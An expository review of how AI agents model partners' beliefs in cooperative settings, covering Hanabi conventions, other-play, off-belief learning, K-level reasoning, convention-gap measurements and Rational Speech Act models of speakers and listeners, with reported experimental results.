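Players draw a new card after playing or discarding. Each card on a stack scores a point, up to 25, but the group scores nothing if it loses all three lives. Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game. This is too few to reveal the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs, so good players also read meaning into each other's choices. If Alice points out Bob's only red card at the start of the game, Bob can infer that it is a red 1, since she would have little reason to mention a card he could not play.

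Experienced players take this further in a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack has reached 1 and the red stack is empty. Alice tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. It is a red 2, which she cannot yet play, but Cara will probably take it for the white 2 and play it by mistake. Bob, whose turn comes between theirs, foresees the mistake and asks why Alice would cause it. The hint makes sense only if Bob holds the red 1 and Alice expects him to play it first. He plays it, Cara then plays her red 2, and one hint has put two cards on the stack. Bob has to consider both Cara's false belief and what Alice expects him to conclude from it.

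A team can avoid such nested beliefs if every player tracks the same public belief, based only on what all the players can see. Suppose that, given the cards on the table, the public probability that Bob's newest card is playable is 0.3. Alice can see the card, and everyone knows that her policy is to hint if it is playable and discard otherwise. If she hints, the public probability rises to 1. If she discards, it falls to 0, so Bob learns about his card even without a hint. The players don't need to work out what Bob thinks Alice thinks, because they have all done the same calculation and know that the others have too.

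The method in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018), known as BAD, uses a public belief. A single controller gives each player a partial policy, a rule specifying which action to take for each thing the player might privately see. When a player acts, the controller infers from the action what that player must have seen. Yuan and colleagues call this "weakly centralized" because private information passes from one player to another through the controller. Since the controller uses only public information, each player can run an identical copy of it, and no player needs to send it a message.

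The copies must be identical, however, so the players must have common knowledge of which observations are public, the starting belief, how to update it, and the partial policy in force on every turn. The method uses an agreement made before the game in place of beliefs about each other's beliefs. If Bob's copy instead takes a discard to mean that his card is playable, he will play a useless card with full confidence.

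### Central training and local execution

Researchers often train cooperative agents with information that the agents will not have once deployed. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a shared critic network estimates how good the agents' actions are, $Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, from every agent's observations or even the full state $s$. Each agent $i$ learns a policy, $\pi_i(a_i\mid\tau^i)$, that depends only on its own history $\tau^i$. The designers then discard the critic and deploy the policies.

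A critic that receives every agent's actions during training makes learning more stable. An agent that learns alone treats its partners as part of the environment, which seems to keep changing as they learn too. The critic can separate these changes from the effects of the agent's own choices. But the deployed agent no longer has the critic's information about its partners. When it can't distinguish between situations, it can only do what training favored on average across them.

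For example, suppose the first coding agent loses 1 point for explaining the rounding rule in a message, and 10 points for leaving it out if its partner has not read the notes. During training, the critic has access to what the partner has read and correctly scores every omission as 0 or −10, but the agent lacks this information. If 5% of its training partners have not read the notes, the agent loses only half a point on average by leaving out the rule, so it learns to leave it out. If half of its partners after deployment have not read them, it loses an average of 5 points each time. The agent has in effect learned a fixed belief about its partners from its training data. It can do better only if its history contains some sign of what the partner knows, such as a question, and if it learned during training to respond to that sign.

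The agent may also lose the partner it trained with. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of this in two games. In the kitchen game, a chef and an assistant both see a list of four dishes, but only the chef knows which one to prepare. They take turns adding an ingredient, and a single wrong one loses the game. In the meeting game, two agents have private calendars with eight time slots. Each can tell the other about a block of time when it is busy, propose a meeting, or declare that no common slot exists.

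Yuan and colleagues' agents use the belief update given earlier. Each agent also estimates what its partner believes about the agent's own private information, so that it can choose actions that inform the partner. The agents learn to do both through centralized training, in which partners reveal their private information after each game and share a rough version of their beliefs. Yuan and colleagues compared these agents with BAD and with COMA, a method that uses a centralized critic. They then paired each agent with a partner from a second training run of the same method. The table gives the percentage of games each pair won.

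| | Kitchen, training partner | Kitchen, new partner | Meeting, training partner | Meeting, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' agents | 95.2 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 70.3 |
| BAD | 95.5 | 38.0 | 78.3 | 46.9 |
| COMA | 90.0 | 43.9 | 94.9 | 52.3 |

Agents of all three kinds did well in the kitchen with their training partners, but BAD and COMA lost more than half of their games there with new partners. In the meeting game, their results with new partners were close to 50%, which an agent can reach by looking at its own calendar and ignoring its partner.

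One kitchen game shows why Yuan and colleagues' agents kept most of their success with new partners. The chef opened with an ingredient that appeared in only one of the four dishes, a move any assistant can understand as long as it knows that the chef adds only correct ingredients. If a chef and an assistant have instead learned that an ingredient found in two dishes stands for one of them, a new assistant will assume the wrong policy and may become confident of the wrong dish. Modelling the partner's belief seems to encourage clear opening moves. When Yuan and colleagues removed belief modelling from their agents, success with new partners fell to 88.0% in the kitchen game and 61.2% in the meeting game.

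The agents still did much worse with new partners in the meeting game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that partners can easily memorise each other's patterns because there are only 256 possible calendars. The test was fairly easy, since both partners had learned by the same method. Agents with different designs would probably differ more in their habits.

### Partner's view or behavioural cue

An agent may behave as if it understood what another agent sees without representing that agent's view. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapts an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one could not see all of it. In the paper's grid world, a learning agent gains 1,000 points if it eats food that a dominant agent cannot see and loses 1,000 if the dominant agent can see the food. The dominant agent has a 180-degree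 field of view and does not learn. To choose well, the learning agent must combine the dominant agent's position and orientation with the food's position.

The best agent saw the world from its own position and moved relative to the direction it was facing. It took the food in 93.4% of the cases where this was safe and avoided it in 99.3% of the cases where it was not. Agents that received a fixed map, or that moved by compass direction, learned the task much less well. A map still contains the information needed to tell what the dominant agent can see, and when Labash and colleagues trained networks only to judge whether that agent could see the food, those with the map learned faster. They exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the training data, while networks with a view from the agent's own position reached only about 83% after twenty. The agents with the map apparently had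 trouble using this information to choose their movements.

Labash and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activations. In three of the four kinds of agent they tried, the probe reliably detected whether the dominant agent saw the food. This shows that these agents computed whether the food was visible to the dominant agent, but they could do so from geometry alone. There were no obstacles, so food was visible whenever it lay within the half of the grid that the dominant agent faced. An agent could follow this rule without representing the other as something that sees. Labash and colleagues call the achievement "level 0" perspective-taking, because their agents trained on the same task for thousands of rounds, whereas children and chimpanzees solve comparable tasks without training. A better test would place a wall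 between the dominant agent and the food, with no further training, and check whether the learning agent then treated the food as safe.

False beliefs provide a harder test. Someone who has not seen an object moved will look for it in the old place, so an observer who relies only on where the object is now will predict the wrong action. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet to predict other agents' behaviour from examples and tested whether it would learn that agents can hold false beliefs. *ToP-ToM* (2023), a paper on trust between robots and people, credits ToMnet with an implicit understanding of false beliefs. But ToMnet predicts only what an agent will do, not what it believes, so its correct predictions could come from a model of the agent's beliefs or from a learned regularity, such as "agents go to where they last saw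 the object". Labash and colleagues point out that ToMnet also saw the whole environment and did not have to act in it.

Recent agents often represent beliefs explicitly, though not always beliefs about a partner. Pritz and Leung first train a network to estimate, from one agent's history, the full state of the world and how uncertain that estimate is. They then train the agents by reinforcement learning without a central critic. In three tasks, the agents outperformed comparable agents that only remembered past observations. In one task, the agents had to ask an "oracle" in one corner of a grid which of three treasures was valuable. Their beliefs were spread over all three treasures before they consulted the oracle and pointed to the right one afterwards.

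The method failed on the fourth task, which required the agents to learn from one another. Ten agents start in the middle of a honeycomb-shaped field with six reward locations, two of which are worth more than the others. Only two agents know which ones, and the other eight can find out only by watching where those two go. Pritz and Leung attribute the failure to the data from which the agents learned their beliefs, in which every agent moved at random. An agent that moves at random is equally likely to head for any location, whatever it knows. The belief update therefore multiplies the probability of every possibility by the same factor, which leaves the belief unchanged. Like the coding agent, the eight agents had a wrong model of their partners, but theirs led them to infer too little instead of too much. The agents without explicit beliefs also did poorly on this task.

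In *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models*, Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026) describe an agent that directly estimates what its partner believes and uses that estimate to choose its next move. The agent starts from its own belief about its surroundings and combines it with the partner's relative position, a prediction of the partner's actions, and a learned model of how the world changes. It uses a Schrödinger bridge, a mathematical method for finding the most likely path between two probability distributions, to turn its own belief into an estimate of its partner's.

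Alcedo and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world, where the agent had to follow another agent to a destination it did not know. It learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no information about the leader's belief. It even outperformed an agent that received the leader's true belief at each moment but no history. Alcedo and colleagues attribute this last advantage to planning that takes context into account; a more accurate estimate of the leader's current belief cannot explain it. The results are preliminary and come from five training runs. The method also assumes that other agents perceive and act as the follower does. If the leader had a narrower field of view, the follower would wrongly assume that the leader saw everything the follower could see.

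## Training agents not to rely on private conventions

Agents that learn by self-play often develop a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand except their own. One agent hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card, though under the rules the hint only identifies which cards are blue.

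Such a code can arise without any designer intending it. Suppose that early in training, Alice happens to say "blue" slightly more often when Bob's leftmost card is playable. Bob then scores slightly more by playing that card after "blue", so he learns to do it more often. This makes "blue" a better hint for Alice to give when the card is playable, so she gives it more often. Eventually the hint reliably means "play your leftmost card". The code is useful because a single hint now conveys both which cards are blue and which card to play. But another training run may start from a different chance pattern and end with "blue" meaning "discard".

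Hu and colleagues found such a clash in 2020 among agents trained with SAD, a self-play method. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". SAD agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

Yu and colleagues tested whether agents do better with new partners that resemble their training partners. They trained 30 agents with three self-play methods and tried all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the training partner. For each method, the correlation between this similarity and the score was 0.87 to 0.91.

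Researchers call the alternative zero-shot coordination. The goal is for independently trained agents to play well together the first time, even though their designers have agreed only on a training method.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, makes private codes unprofitable by shuffling labels during training. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, an agent learns to maximise

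$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

its average score with a partner whose labels a random $\phi$ has changed.

Because the colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, training can show each player every game in its own random recolouring. When Alice says "blue", Bob may receive the hint as "red". The hint keeps its literal meaning because it still points to the same cards. But a rule that applies only to "blue" works in about one game in five, so it brings little reward and training does not reinforce it.

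The same idea solves the version of the lever game in which self-play agents failed with strangers. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. The 0.9 lever is the only one that agents can still identify after shuffling. Agents trained by other-play choose it and score 0.9 even with strangers.

Other-play cannot remove conventions that treat all colours alike. One agent in the 2020 experiments used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which means the same thing however the colours are relabelled. Other-play cannot remove conventions based on rank either, because a 1 has to go on the stack before a 2, so the ranks are not interchangeable.

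When SAD agents played with agents from other training runs, other-play raised their average score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training SAD agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. These averages count the points scored in games where the players lost all their lives. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed (the number that starts a training run's random choices). Cross-play between such similar agents is therefore a weak test of how well an agent will play with people.

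In Yu and colleagues' experiments, however, other-play lowered the SAD agents' cross-play score from 14.12 to 11.35. This may be partly because their agents differed only in random seed, while those in the 2020 experiments also differed in network design. Other-play has less to correct when the self-play agents are more alike to begin with.

Other-play does seem to work even when partners are trained with different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied details of the learning code for agents that play another cooperative game, Yokai. Across the 11 versions that learned to play competently, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. All the versions were modifications of one algorithm, so agents from independent teams might differ more.

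Another limitation of other-play is that designers must specify the symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, avoid this by giving agents a large bonus for keeping their choices random during training. They prove, for an idealised form of learning, that a high enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the symmetries. They report higher cross-play scores in Hanabi than earlier specialised methods achieved. In Yokai, however, a bonus high enough to lead all runs to the same policy produced an extremely poor one.

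### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, change how agents interpret one another's actions. The method works as follows:

1. The designers choose a base policy $\pi_0$, usually one that picks legal actions at random.
2. The learning agent interprets the past as if $\pi_0$ had chosen every action. Its belief about the full history $\tau$, given its own history $\tau^i$, is

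$$\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)=P(\tau\mid\tau^i,\pi_0).$$

3. It estimates the value of each available action $a$ by assuming that everyone will play the new policy $\pi_1$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big].$$

4. It favours the actions with the highest values, choosing each with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$. A lower temperature $T$ makes it choose the best action more consistently.

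Here $s$ is the current state, $\tau'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the reward the agents can then expect if they all play $\pi_1$.

With a random base policy, an agent can infer from a hint only what the rules guarantee. Suppose Alice has started to use "blue" as a code, so that Bob's leftmost card is playable 90% of the time when she says it. Among all the hands that fit the literal hint, that card is playable only 30% of the time. In self-play, Bob would learn that playing the card usually works. In off-belief learning, the training program draws an imaginary hand for him from $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ and scores his move on that hand. The card is playable in only 30% of these imaginary hands, so Bob does not learn the code and Alice gains nothing by using it.

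The first level of off-belief learning solves Cat and Dog, where Alice can light a lamp or remove a wall to help Bob name an animal. If Bob sees the lamp on, he assumes that Alice acted at random, so he learns nothing about the animal and ends the game. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal and name it correctly, whatever Alice's reason for removing the wall. Alice expects Bob to play this way, so she removes the wall, and they earn 5 points.

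Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents with each method and tried every combination of Alice and Bob. Self-play agents scored 10 in about half of the combinations and −10 in the rest. Agents trained by off-belief learning scored 5 every time.

They also prove that each base policy leads to exactly one new policy for any $T$ above zero. The proof works backwards from the last move, where the rewards and the belief are already fixed, and so is the value of each action. These values determine the policy at the last move, which determines the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. Two teams that agree on $\pi_0$ and $T$ should therefore arrive at the same policy without exchanging any code. The argument fails in self-play because the belief depends on the policy the agents are still learning.

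This guarantee applies only to games where players take turns. If two players choose levers simultaneously, neither has a past action to interpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can have the players choose one after the other and hide the first choice from the second player, but the order may affect the resulting policy. The guarantee also assumes exact learning.

Designers can then reintroduce conventions one step at a time. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its base policy, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. A level 1 agent gives hints that help its partner, so a level 2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. It can also infer that a partner who passes up a move that looks good may know a reason not to make it. Each convention builds on behaviour at the level below instead of on an accident of training. In practice, small errors grow from level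 to level, and in Cat and Dog the higher levels began to differ between runs.

### K-level reasoning and the Hanabi results

K-level reasoning also builds a hierarchy from a random policy, but a level $k$ agent assumes that its partner plays at level $k-1$ in the future as well as in the past. In Cat and Dog, a level 1 Alice would expect Bob to act at random even after he sees the animal. She would gain nothing by removing the wall, so she would end the game for 1 point. The same assumption gives agents little reason to offer hints in Hanabi, where the first level scores only about 4 points.

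Hu and colleagues tried K-level reasoning in 2020 without success. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) improved it by training all the levels at once. When they trained the levels in sequence, each agent learned the quirks of the finished agent below it. Level 5 agents lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with the level 4 agent they had trained with, but in about 20% of games with level 4 agents from other runs. Training the levels together reduced the loss rate with agents from other runs to 0.6%, because each agent had to cope with a partner that kept changing. Training one more agent to play well with every level improved the results further.

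The following table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with Clone Bot, which imitates human moves from about 209,000 games on the website Board Game Arena. The K-level results come from Cui and colleagues, and the others come from the 2021 paper on off-belief learning.

| Method | Training partner | Agent from another run | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
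| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level, levels in sequence | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level, with the extra agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Other-play agents did well with one another partly because they nearly always settled on the same convention, hinting a card's rank to mean "play it". With a partner trained to use colour hints instead, they scored only 4.05, while level 4 off-belief agents scored 21.78.

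Off-belief learning and the best K-level method have similar scores with Clone Bot. Cui and colleagues claim the best result, but they list the level 4 off-belief agents at 16.00, where the 2021 paper reports 16.76. K-level training has the practical advantage of not needing a simulator that can restart play from imaginary hands. Clone Bot is only a stand-in for human players, and neither paper tested its agents with live people.

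### Measuring conventions in trained agents

Scores show that a convention has failed but not what it was. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, therefore compare how often played cards fail with how often they should fail if hints had only their literal meaning:

$$\text{convention gap}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat p_n-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_n.$$

For the $n$th card played, $\hat p_n$ is the literal probability of failure, and $y_n$ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it did not. For example, if hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and five of them would fail, $\hat p_n$ is 5/8. If players consistently succeed with such cards more than 3/8 of the time, they probably have more than literal information.

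Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many games, the gap is zero if the shuffle is fair, players use only the record of the game, and their partners' choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap can arise without an agreed code, for example when a partner prefers to hint playable cards.

The gap between the average literal probability of failure and the actual failure rate rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 of off-belief learning to 21.7 at level 5. The level 5 agents played riskier cards, with a literal probability of failure of 24.1% compared with 7.8% at level 1, but they failed less often, 2.4% of the time compared with 6.3%. Human pairs had a gap of 26.2 points, but they came from a website whose players publish and teach a system of conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap.

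*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) identified where in the game these conventions appear. About three quarters of the level 5 gap came from cards that agents played immediately after their partner hinted the card's colour. If the hints were taken literally, these plays should have failed 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% did. The agents had in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this card". Humans had almost the same gap in this situation, at 40.9 percentage points compared with 40.3 for the agents. For both groups, conventions mattered most in the middle of the game.

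The largest difference was in hints meant to make a player play a card other than the one hinted at, as in the finesse. Humans sometimes played a card that no hint had touched right after a colour hint about another card. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Level 5 agents rarely made them. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express such a hint. But the human players had learned the finesse from their community, so the comparison does not show that people would invent it with a stranger.

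Fukushima and Puphal also measured how much the level 5 agents depended on their main convention. When they blocked plays immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they forbade agents to play any card known only by its colour, the average score fell by 5.77 points. These losses may overstate the convention's value because the agents had no chance to retrain and find a substitute.

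### The cost of grounded play

A grounded policy, like that of level 1, relies only on what the rules guarantee. It is safer with strangers because it does not assume a shared code, but it gives up the information such a code would convey. In Cat and Dog, it earns half as many points as a policy that uses an agreed meaning for the lamp. In Hanabi, level 1 agents score about 3 points less with their training partners than level 4 agents do with theirs.

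Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how often agents play with partners from other training runs. Based on the scores in the table, SAD does better on average than level 1 only if more than about 86% of games are with training partners. The threshold would be lower for agents that already resemble one another more closely. Level 4 scores higher than both with either kind of partner, but it requires more agreement among designers than level 1 does, because they must choose the same number of levels as well as the same base policy.

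Grounded play is not always safe with a partner that uses conventions. When a level 1 agent played with a level 5 partner, its plays of cards that had received no hint failed 19.5 percentage points more often than the literal prediction, though they made up only 4% of its plays. The partner would probably have hinted a playable card, so the lack of a hint suggested that the card was not playable. The level 1 agent could not make that inference.

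People can make the opposite mistake by reading an intention into a hint that has none. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games in which a person played with one of three programs, assigned at random for each game. One program, Intentional, chose hints to prompt a particular action, while another, Outer, gave informative hints without considering how the person would interpret them. Going by the literal content of the hints, people took similar risks with both programs, but 17.6% of their plays failed with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. When people played a card on their next move after a hint, the play failed 8.3% of the time with Intentional and 30.8% with Outer. Outer's hints were true, but people probably took some of them as instructions to play.

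## Messages shaped by what the listener knows

In research on emergent communication, agents develop a code during training from symbols that initially mean nothing, whereas the rules of Hanabi give every hint a literal meaning before anyone plays. In the standard test, the referential game, a speaker sees a target object and sends a message, which a listener uses to pick the target from several candidates. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) traces the game to the philosopher David Lewis. Versions of the game differ in whether the speaker also sees the other candidates, how many symbols a message may contain, and whether the listener can reply before choosing.

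*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) uses a simple version with 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The speaker sees only the target and sends two symbols from an alphabet of eight, so it has 64 possible messages. The listener sees the target and four other objects. Both agents earn 1 point if the listener picks the target and nothing otherwise.

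The reward turns random symbols into a code through the same kind of feedback that produces private hints in Hanabi. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the speaker's network, training moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^S(m\mid t)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\pi^S(m\mid t)$ is the probability of sending message $m$ for target $t$. A message therefore becomes more likely for a target when it leads to a correct guess. A small bonus for varied choices keeps both agents from settling too early. By the end of training, they succeed in about 97% of games. In one of the resulting codes, the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape, so "cg" means a red square and "hc" a blue circle.

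This success shows that the pair is coordinated, but not that the speaker represents what the listener knows. The speaker's message depends only on the target, so a list of the 32 objects and their messages would work equally well. The speaker sends "cg" for a red square whether the other candidates are all red or all blue, and it would send "cg" to a listener that had never learned the code.

High average accuracy can also hide failures in the cases where the listener's view matters most. Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020), in *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, trained agents to distinguish between two objects that varied in colour, shape and position. The listener chose correctly 90.1% of the time overall, but only 53.0% of the time when the objects had the same or similar colours, compared with 50% for guessing. The speaker sent "okccc" for almost every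 yellow or white object, which distinguishes these objects from a blue one but doesn't distinguish yellow from white.

A better test is to keep the target fixed and change what the listener sees or knows. If the speaker takes the listener into account, its message should change in a way that helps the listener.

### A speaker that models its listener

The Rational Speech Act model, or RSA, describes such a speaker mathematically. It starts with a literal listener, who considers every object that fits the words. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, write the probability that this listener picks object $o$ after hearing utterance $u$ as

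$$L_0(o\mid u,C)\;\propto\;\mathcal{L}(o,u)\,P(o).$$

$C$ is the set of objects in view, $\mathcal{L}(o,u)$ is 1 if $u$ is true of $o$ and 0 if not, and $P(o)$ is how likely the object was to be the target before anyone spoke. The speaker then weighs the listener's chance of success against the effort of speaking:

$$S_1(u\mid o,C)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\alpha\,U(u;o,C)\big),\qquad U(u;o,C)=\log L_0(o\mid u,C)-\text{cost}(u).$$

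A higher $\alpha$ makes the speaker choose the best utterance more consistently.

This speaker still makes an egocentric assumption if it uses its own view as $C$. Suppose that Bob can also see an object $o_h$ that a curtain hides from Alice. She doesn't know what it is, but she can average over the possibilities:

$$U_{\text{asym}}(u;o,C)=\sum_{o_h}P(o_h)\log L_0(o\mid u,C\cup\{o_h\})-\text{cost}(u).$$

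For example, Alice sees a blue circle and a red square, and she wants Bob to pick the blue circle. The hidden object is equally likely to be a circle or a square, and equally likely to be any of four colours. Alice incurs a penalty of 0.1 for saying "the circle" and 0.2 for saying "the blue circle".

Based only on what Alice can see, "the circle" and "the blue circle" both identify the target with certainty, so the shorter phrase is better. But there is a one-half chance that the hidden object is also a circle, in which case "the circle" leaves Bob to guess between two objects. "The blue circle" is ambiguous only if the hidden object is also a blue circle, and the chance of that is one in eight.

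| Message | Utility on Alice's view | Utility averaged over hidden objects | Bob's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the circle" | −0.10 | −0.45 | 75% |
| "the blue circle" | −0.20 | −0.29 | 94% |

Once Alice averages, the longer phrase is better. If these are her only options and $\alpha$ is 5, she says "the blue circle" 69% of the time, compared with 38% if she considers only her own view.

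The extra word is useful only because Bob might pick something that Alice cannot see. If he knows which object the curtain hides from her and ignores it, "the circle" always works. Suppose he ignores the hidden object with probability $w$. When that object is a circle, he picks the right one after "the circle" with probability $(1+w)/2$. With the costs above, the word "blue" is worth adding only if $w$ is less than about 0.53. Alice therefore has to estimate both what Bob might see and how reliably he takes her perspective.

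Bob has a similar decision to make. If he expects Alice to be specific, he gains little by working out what she can see. In Hawkins and colleagues' model of this division of labour, each person chooses how much weight to give the other's perspective, from 0 to 1, and more weight takes more effort. At one level of effort, the best weights in their simulation were 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. The speaker switched to the longest available description at a weight of 0.325, so further effort would not have changed what she said.

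### How people handle hidden objects

Hawkins and colleagues then tested whether people adapt in this way. In the first experiment, 83 pairs played a referential game online with objects that varied in shape, colour and texture. In some rounds, curtains hid one or two of the objects from the speaker. When the target was the only visible object of its shape, speakers used 1.25 more words on average if there were curtains. A visible object with the same shape as the target had a smaller effect, adding 0.56 words when there were no curtains. The extra words gave the target's colour and, more often, its texture.

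The speakers added words in case a hidden object had the same shape as the target, but none did. Listeners chose wrongly in only 2.5% of rounds, with no significant difference between conditions. The experiment shows that people adapt to what a listener might see, but it cannot show that the extra words helped.

The second experiment repeated a well-known study by Keysar and colleagues, in which speakers followed a script. For example, the speaker asked for "the tape" when both people could see a cassette tape and only the listener could see a roll of tape. Hawkins and colleagues had some speakers send the original messages and let others choose their own words. Listeners tried to move the object hidden from the speaker in 51% of the critical rounds with scripted messages, compared with 20% when speakers wrote their own.

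Independent raters judged that the scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the target. The speakers' own phrases fitted the target much better, even though the speakers could not see the object they had to rule out. Some of the listeners' apparent egocentrism may therefore have come from scripts that were less specific than real speech. But extra detail did not always help. Listeners made the most errors with a pair of brushes so similar that almost any description fitted both.

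Across both conditions, errors fell from 43% in the first critical round to 30% in the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as listeners trying harder after finding that they could not rely on the speaker. That is plausible, but listeners also learned when they had chosen wrongly. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the curtains, since listeners also improved on unscripted messages.

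### Artificial speakers with listener models

A listener may see everything the speaker sees and still lack the knowledge to understand a description. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) tests this with a speaker trained on photographs from five domains, such as food and vehicles, and listeners that each know only one. Even with descriptions written by people, listeners choosing among six photographs were correct only 19% of the time outside their own domain and 83% within it.

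Before sending a description, the speaker runs a simulator, a network trained to predict which photograph the listener will choose. If the simulator predicts the wrong photograph, the program adjusts the internal state from which the speaker generates its words, and the speaker tries again. This repeats until the simulator predicts the right photograph or the program reaches a limit. The speaker's underlying language model stays the same, so the speaker keeps its full vocabulary for other listeners.

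The experiment included an egocentric baseline, a speaker whose simulator models a listener who knows what the speaker knows. This speaker did better than one without a simulator when the listener knew the domain, but no better when the listener did not. Simulating the actual type of listener helped in both cases.

*Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Neubig and Bisk, 2021) studies a harder case, in which the speaker doesn't know in advance what kind of listener it has. Each listener knows 5,000 words spread unevenly over ten languages, and the pair plays 20 games in a row. In each game, the speaker prepares 50 descriptions, five per language, and uses its model of the listener to choose the one most likely to succeed. The model updates after each game based on what the listener chose. Zhu and colleagues first trained the model on 80 other listeners so that it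 could adapt to a new one from a few examples.

The table below gives the percentage of correct choices. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the speaker in the middle column assumes every new listener resembles the one it trained with.

| Test | No listener model | Assumes a familiar listener | Models this listener | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, known domain | 52.3 | 65.1 | 71.8 | 16.7 |
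| *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, unknown domain | 19.1 | 19.1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, new listeners | 37.4 | 42.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |

The gain in the unknown domain is small, and some of the adapted descriptions are strange. The speaker produced "must bookshelves in the salad?" for a photograph of a salad when the listener knew only indoor scenes. It described a pink food truck as "pink donuts" to a listener that specialized in food. Such phrases may work for an artificial listener that responds to "bookshelves" or "pink", but a person might not understand them.

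A probe of the speaker's internal state identified the listener's domain no better than chance before the first adjustment, but almost perfectly after three. So the speaker's plan for its message came to contain information about the listener. However, the researchers had told the speaker which simulator to use, and each simulator was specific to one domain, so the probe results do not show that the speaker worked out the listener's knowledge for itself. Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence that a speaker can do this, because their model's predictions of each listener's choices improved over the 20 games.

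Zhu and colleagues' speaker succeeded 87% of the time with the listeners used in its training, but 37.4% of the time with new ones when it had no listener model. When they used the actual listener in place of a listener model, success rose to 91.2%. Most failures therefore came from an inaccurate picture of the listener, since one of the 50 descriptions was nearly always suitable.

### When the listener model is wrong

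A speaker can be right about what the listener sees and which words it knows, but wrong about how it reasons. Suppose Alice wants to pick out one of three objects, a red circle, a red square or a blue circle, and says only "red". A literal listener has to guess between the two red objects, but a listener that models how Alice chooses her words infers that she means the red circle, because she could have said "square" to identify the red square.

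Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, number the steps by which speakers and listeners reason about each other. Level 0 is a literal listener, level 1 is a speaker who models that listener, level 2 is a listener who models that speaker, and level 3 is a speaker who relies on the level 2 listener's inferences. With five candidate images, the level 3 speaker used an average of 1.09 words per message, compared with 1.24 for the level 1 speaker.

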